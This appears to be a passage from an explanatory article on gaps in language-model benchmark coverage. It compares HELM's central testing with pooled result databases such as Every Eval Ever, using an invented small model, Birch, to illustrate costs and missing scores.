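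HELM also depended on model owners for access. The team chose prominent models it could access, and a third of the 30 came from OpenAI. It could test three closed models because their owners agreed, but it could not test Google's PaLM or DeepMind's Gopher. This affects one of HELM's main findings, that open models were less accurate than the rest. Liang and colleagues expected PaLM and Gopher to be quite accurate, so the true gap may have been larger than measured.

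Expensive tests covered fewer models even within HELM. The test of how well models write disinformation needed paid human judges, so the team ran it on only six models that had scored well at summarizing. The summarizing scores are public, but nobody can use them to correct for this selection, because the team didn't run the disinformation test on any model that summarized poorly.

### HELM since 2022

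*Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) analyzed a version of HELM that had grown to 37 models. In December 2023, Liang, Mai and colleagues wrote in *HELM Lite* that the original goal had been to evaluate every language model they had access to, and introduced a lighter set of tests. Stanford CRFM, the research center that runs HELM, later added leaderboards for safety, images, medicine, finance and other areas.

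When leaderboards score different sets of models, a table that combines them has gaps. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested BenchPress on a combined table of HELM scores that was 57% full, compared with 96% for HELM in 2022.

According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained HELM since 1 June 2026 and will add no new evaluations to its leaderboards. They still accept code that lets other people run HELM's tests on a new model, but only if the model is "notable", which means widely adopted, described in a peer-reviewed publication or of significant interest to a particular community. The policy excludes "low-effort finetunes". A model released this autumn will therefore not appear on HELM's leaderboards, however good or famous it is.

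### What goes into an Every Eval Ever record

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard file format for evaluation results and a public database of files in that format, to which anyone can contribute. Software converts the output of three common testing programs, including HELM, and volunteers have written converters for many leaderboards.

| A record must have | A record may also have |
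|---|---|
| Where the result came from, and whether the developer or someone else ran the test | When the test took place |
| The testing software | Settings such as the limit on answer length |
| The model | The service or program that ran the model |
| The dataset, the metric and the score | A margin of error, and the model's individual answers |

The list of required fields is short so that old and badly documented results can still be included. As a result, most records lack the details a reader needs to compare two scores. Fewer than 2% of records include the name of the service that ran the model.

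When two results conflict, the database keeps both. One source gives Meta's LLaMA 65B a score of 63.7 on MMLU and another gives it 48.8, because they used different testing software. Each result has its own record that lists the software, and the maintainers don't decide which is right. Nobody can edit an accepted record. A correction goes in as a new record, and the old one stays with a note pointing to its replacement.

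But readers may not see the conflict. Many will find these results through *Evaluation Cards*, a website that draws on the database. When a model has several results on a benchmark, the site's summary view shows their median, according to EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart*. For LLaMA's two results, the median would be the midpoint, 56.25, a score that neither test produced. The separate results appear only in the more detailed view.

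Keeping individual answers has already exposed faults in HELM. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 of its benchmarks on three older open models and compared the answers one by one. HELM had officially scored one of the models, Pythia-6.9B, at zero on a reasoning test. The model's answers all began with a line break, which HELM's software treated as the end of the answer, so the software graded empty text. In the rerun, the model scored low but above zero. On another benchmark, an update to a data-processing library had changed which 1,000 examples the software selected, and the old and new sets did not overlap. A central tester makes scores comparable, but a fault in its software can affect all of them. Outsiders can find such a fault only if the tester publishes the answers, as HELM does.

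### Who is in the database

| Collection | Date | Models | Benchmarks | Results | Share of model-benchmark pairs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | May 2026 | 22,235 | 2,273 | about 230,000 | 0.5% at most |
| *Evaluation Cards* | June 2026 | 5,816 | 635 | about 102,000 | 1.4% |

The first row overstates the number of models, because the database doesn't merge different spellings of a name. Its list of the 25 most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", and it also includes an entry for "Human". *Evaluation Cards* merges names but covers fewer results, so merging explains only part of the difference between the rows.

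EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* counted 134,652 distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric on the website in November 2026, up from 50,461 in the paper. About 92% came from third parties and 8% from the models' own developers. In the paper, outside checks were scarcest for agent benchmarks, where only the developer had reported a result in 15.1% of cases, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks. The low safety figure fits with how rarely developers put safety scores in their announcements.

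Batzner and colleagues report a long tail of little-tested models and a concentration at the top. By their counts, the 25 most-used benchmarks supply about 25% of all results, and the 25 most-tested models about 8%. One of those 25 models is listed as "Human", and 23 of the other 24 come from five companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They emphasize that American models dominate, with 18 of the 24. They also say that data availability biases their coverage, so these shares reflect what was easy to collect as well as what people tested.

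About 71% of the results came through alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers, and 12% came from Hugging Face. The 27,444 Hugging Face results, exactly six for each of 4,574 models, evidently all come from the second Open LLM Leaderboard, so that leaderboard's limits apply to them too.

### One little-known model under each approach

Birch, the invented model from a small university group, has published scores only in mathematics and Swahili reading. Suppose a central tester runs only English tests, as HELM did in 2022.

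| Test | Published now | After pooling | After central testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 58 | 58, with its source and any known settings | A new score, comparable with other models' |
| Coding | | | A new score |
| General knowledge | | | A new score |
| Swahili reading | 64 | 64, with its source and any known settings | Nothing new |

Pooling would take little work, perhaps an hour to write the files. It would make Birch's scores easier to find, and anyone comparing Swahili models could see the 64 alongside other results on the same test. If the mathematics score came from GSM8K, a tool from the EvalEval Coalition could also copy it to Birch's page on Hugging Face. The tool handles only four benchmarks so far, all well known, so it couldn't copy the Swahili score.

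Birch would still have two scores, because pooling only collects results from tests that people chose to run and can't add a coding score that nobody produced. Pooling can even make the imbalance look worse. GPT-4o has 4,443 results in a database with 2,273 benchmarks, so it must have more than one result for some of them, while the average model has about ten in total. If Birch's developers had run a third test and withheld a bad result, the database would be missing it too.

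However, the database also accepts results that never appeared in a paper or on a leaderboard. If a student has tested Birch on a coding benchmark and left the result on a laptop, submitting that result would fill a gap. Pooling makes scores easier to publish, and some scores are missing because they were never published.

Central testing would give Birch three new scores under the same conditions as its competitors'. In 2022, HELM used between 540 and 1,570 GPU hours to test each of its five open models with 20 billion parameters or fewer. At an assumed $2 an hour, that is about $1,100 to $3,100 per model, a lot for one that few people use. Testing could be much cheaper now. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite earlier work showing that HELM could cut its testing a hundredfold and still rank models almost as reliably, which would bring Birch's bill below $35.

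Money may therefore matter less than whether the operator puts Birch on the list. The first version of HELM also wouldn't have given Birch a new score in Swahili, perhaps the language Birch was built for. Even a complete table of 30 famous models on English tests doesn't show how other models perform, or how any model performs in other languages.

This is still an improvement for the models on the list, as long as the operator publishes every result. The remaining bias is in which models get tested, and readers can see that from the list. Closed models are a partial exception, because their owners can test them privately and then refuse access.

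### How each project answers the problem

HELM was designed to make its omissions visible. The paper first sets out a broad scheme of tasks, subject areas, languages and qualities worth measuring, then marks which parts were tested. Stanford HAI listed some of what the first version missed, including languages other than English and newer uses such as writing advertising copy. Filling the gaps still depends on other researchers, and the paper calls on them to test the missing models. It also calls for standards on research access.

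The people pooling scores also want gaps to stay visible. EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* lists "We do not impute" among the website's principles, so a cell stays empty if nobody published a score. BenchPress would instead fill it with a prediction that takes little compute. That could help someone choosing a model, but it could also be mistaken for a test result.

Another principle is "Gaps are data", explained as "silence about a safety benchmark is itself information." That is fair for a large company that almost certainly ran the test. But the *Quickstart* goes too far when it calls every undisclosed detail "a claim deliberately not made". Birch's makers, for example, may have had no money for a coding test.

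The team behind Every Eval Ever hopes that the database will also change what people test. In IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, project leader Leshem Choshen says the database can help researchers "see what's missing". Another member, Avijit Ghosh, says people won't have to keep repeating the same expensive evaluations. Pooling results would indirectly widen coverage if researchers spent the savings on models like Birch, but nobody has yet shown that they do.

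### Paying for the missing tests

Testing every model on every benchmark would cost too much, so someone has to decide which tests come first. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing all the results in their database would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, or about 2 cents to $1.60 per result. At the higher price, filling the 3.6 million empty cells in the June version of *Evaluation Cards* would cost about $5.8 million. But the estimate is based on very short tests of 120,000 tokens each and excludes the cost of an AI judge. An average HELM run used about 2.5 million tokens, roughly 20 times as many, so the total could pass $100 million. Many of those cells, such as image tests for text-only models, would be pointless to fill.

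Stanford CRFM and the company Arabic.AI built *HELM Arabic*, released in December 2025, to test models in a less-covered language. Four of the top ten were multilingual open-weight models from Alibaba, Meta and DeepSeek. Open-weight models made specifically for Arabic did worse than the other groups. CRFM suggests that their age may be the reason, since the newest of these families dated from October 2024, so the results don't show that specializing in Arabic is a bad strategy. The leaderboard still lets people choosing an Arabic model compare scores from a common set of tests.

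Middle East AI News' *Stanford CRFM collabs with Arabic AI for HELM Arabic leaderboard* reports that Arabic.AI's own model came first across the leaderboard's seven benchmarks. Arabic.AI had a conflict of interest because it helped build the leaderboard, but readers can check the result because CRFM published every request and response. In June 2026, CRFM posted a correction about a bug in the first version. By then HELM was in maintenance mode, so the leaderboard won't include new Arabic models.

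Partners can also steer central testing toward their own needs. HELM's leaderboard for very long documents was a collaboration with the luxury-goods group LVMH, with money from a Stanford program for industrial affiliates, according to 4o4 AI. The leaderboard filled a gap, because developers had used different versions of the same tests, which made their scores impossible to compare. But speakers of a language with little commercial value are less likely to find such a partner.

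IBM is working on an index with different priorities, the Next Billion AI Index. It will look at how affordable, open and easy to deploy models are, especially where resources are limited, and whether the communities that use them have validated them. IBM's account doesn't include results yet.

Every Eval Ever offers contributors co-authorship of its papers for substantial contributions. This rewards people for sharing results, but they can earn it with another batch of GPT-4o scores as well as with Birch's first coding score.
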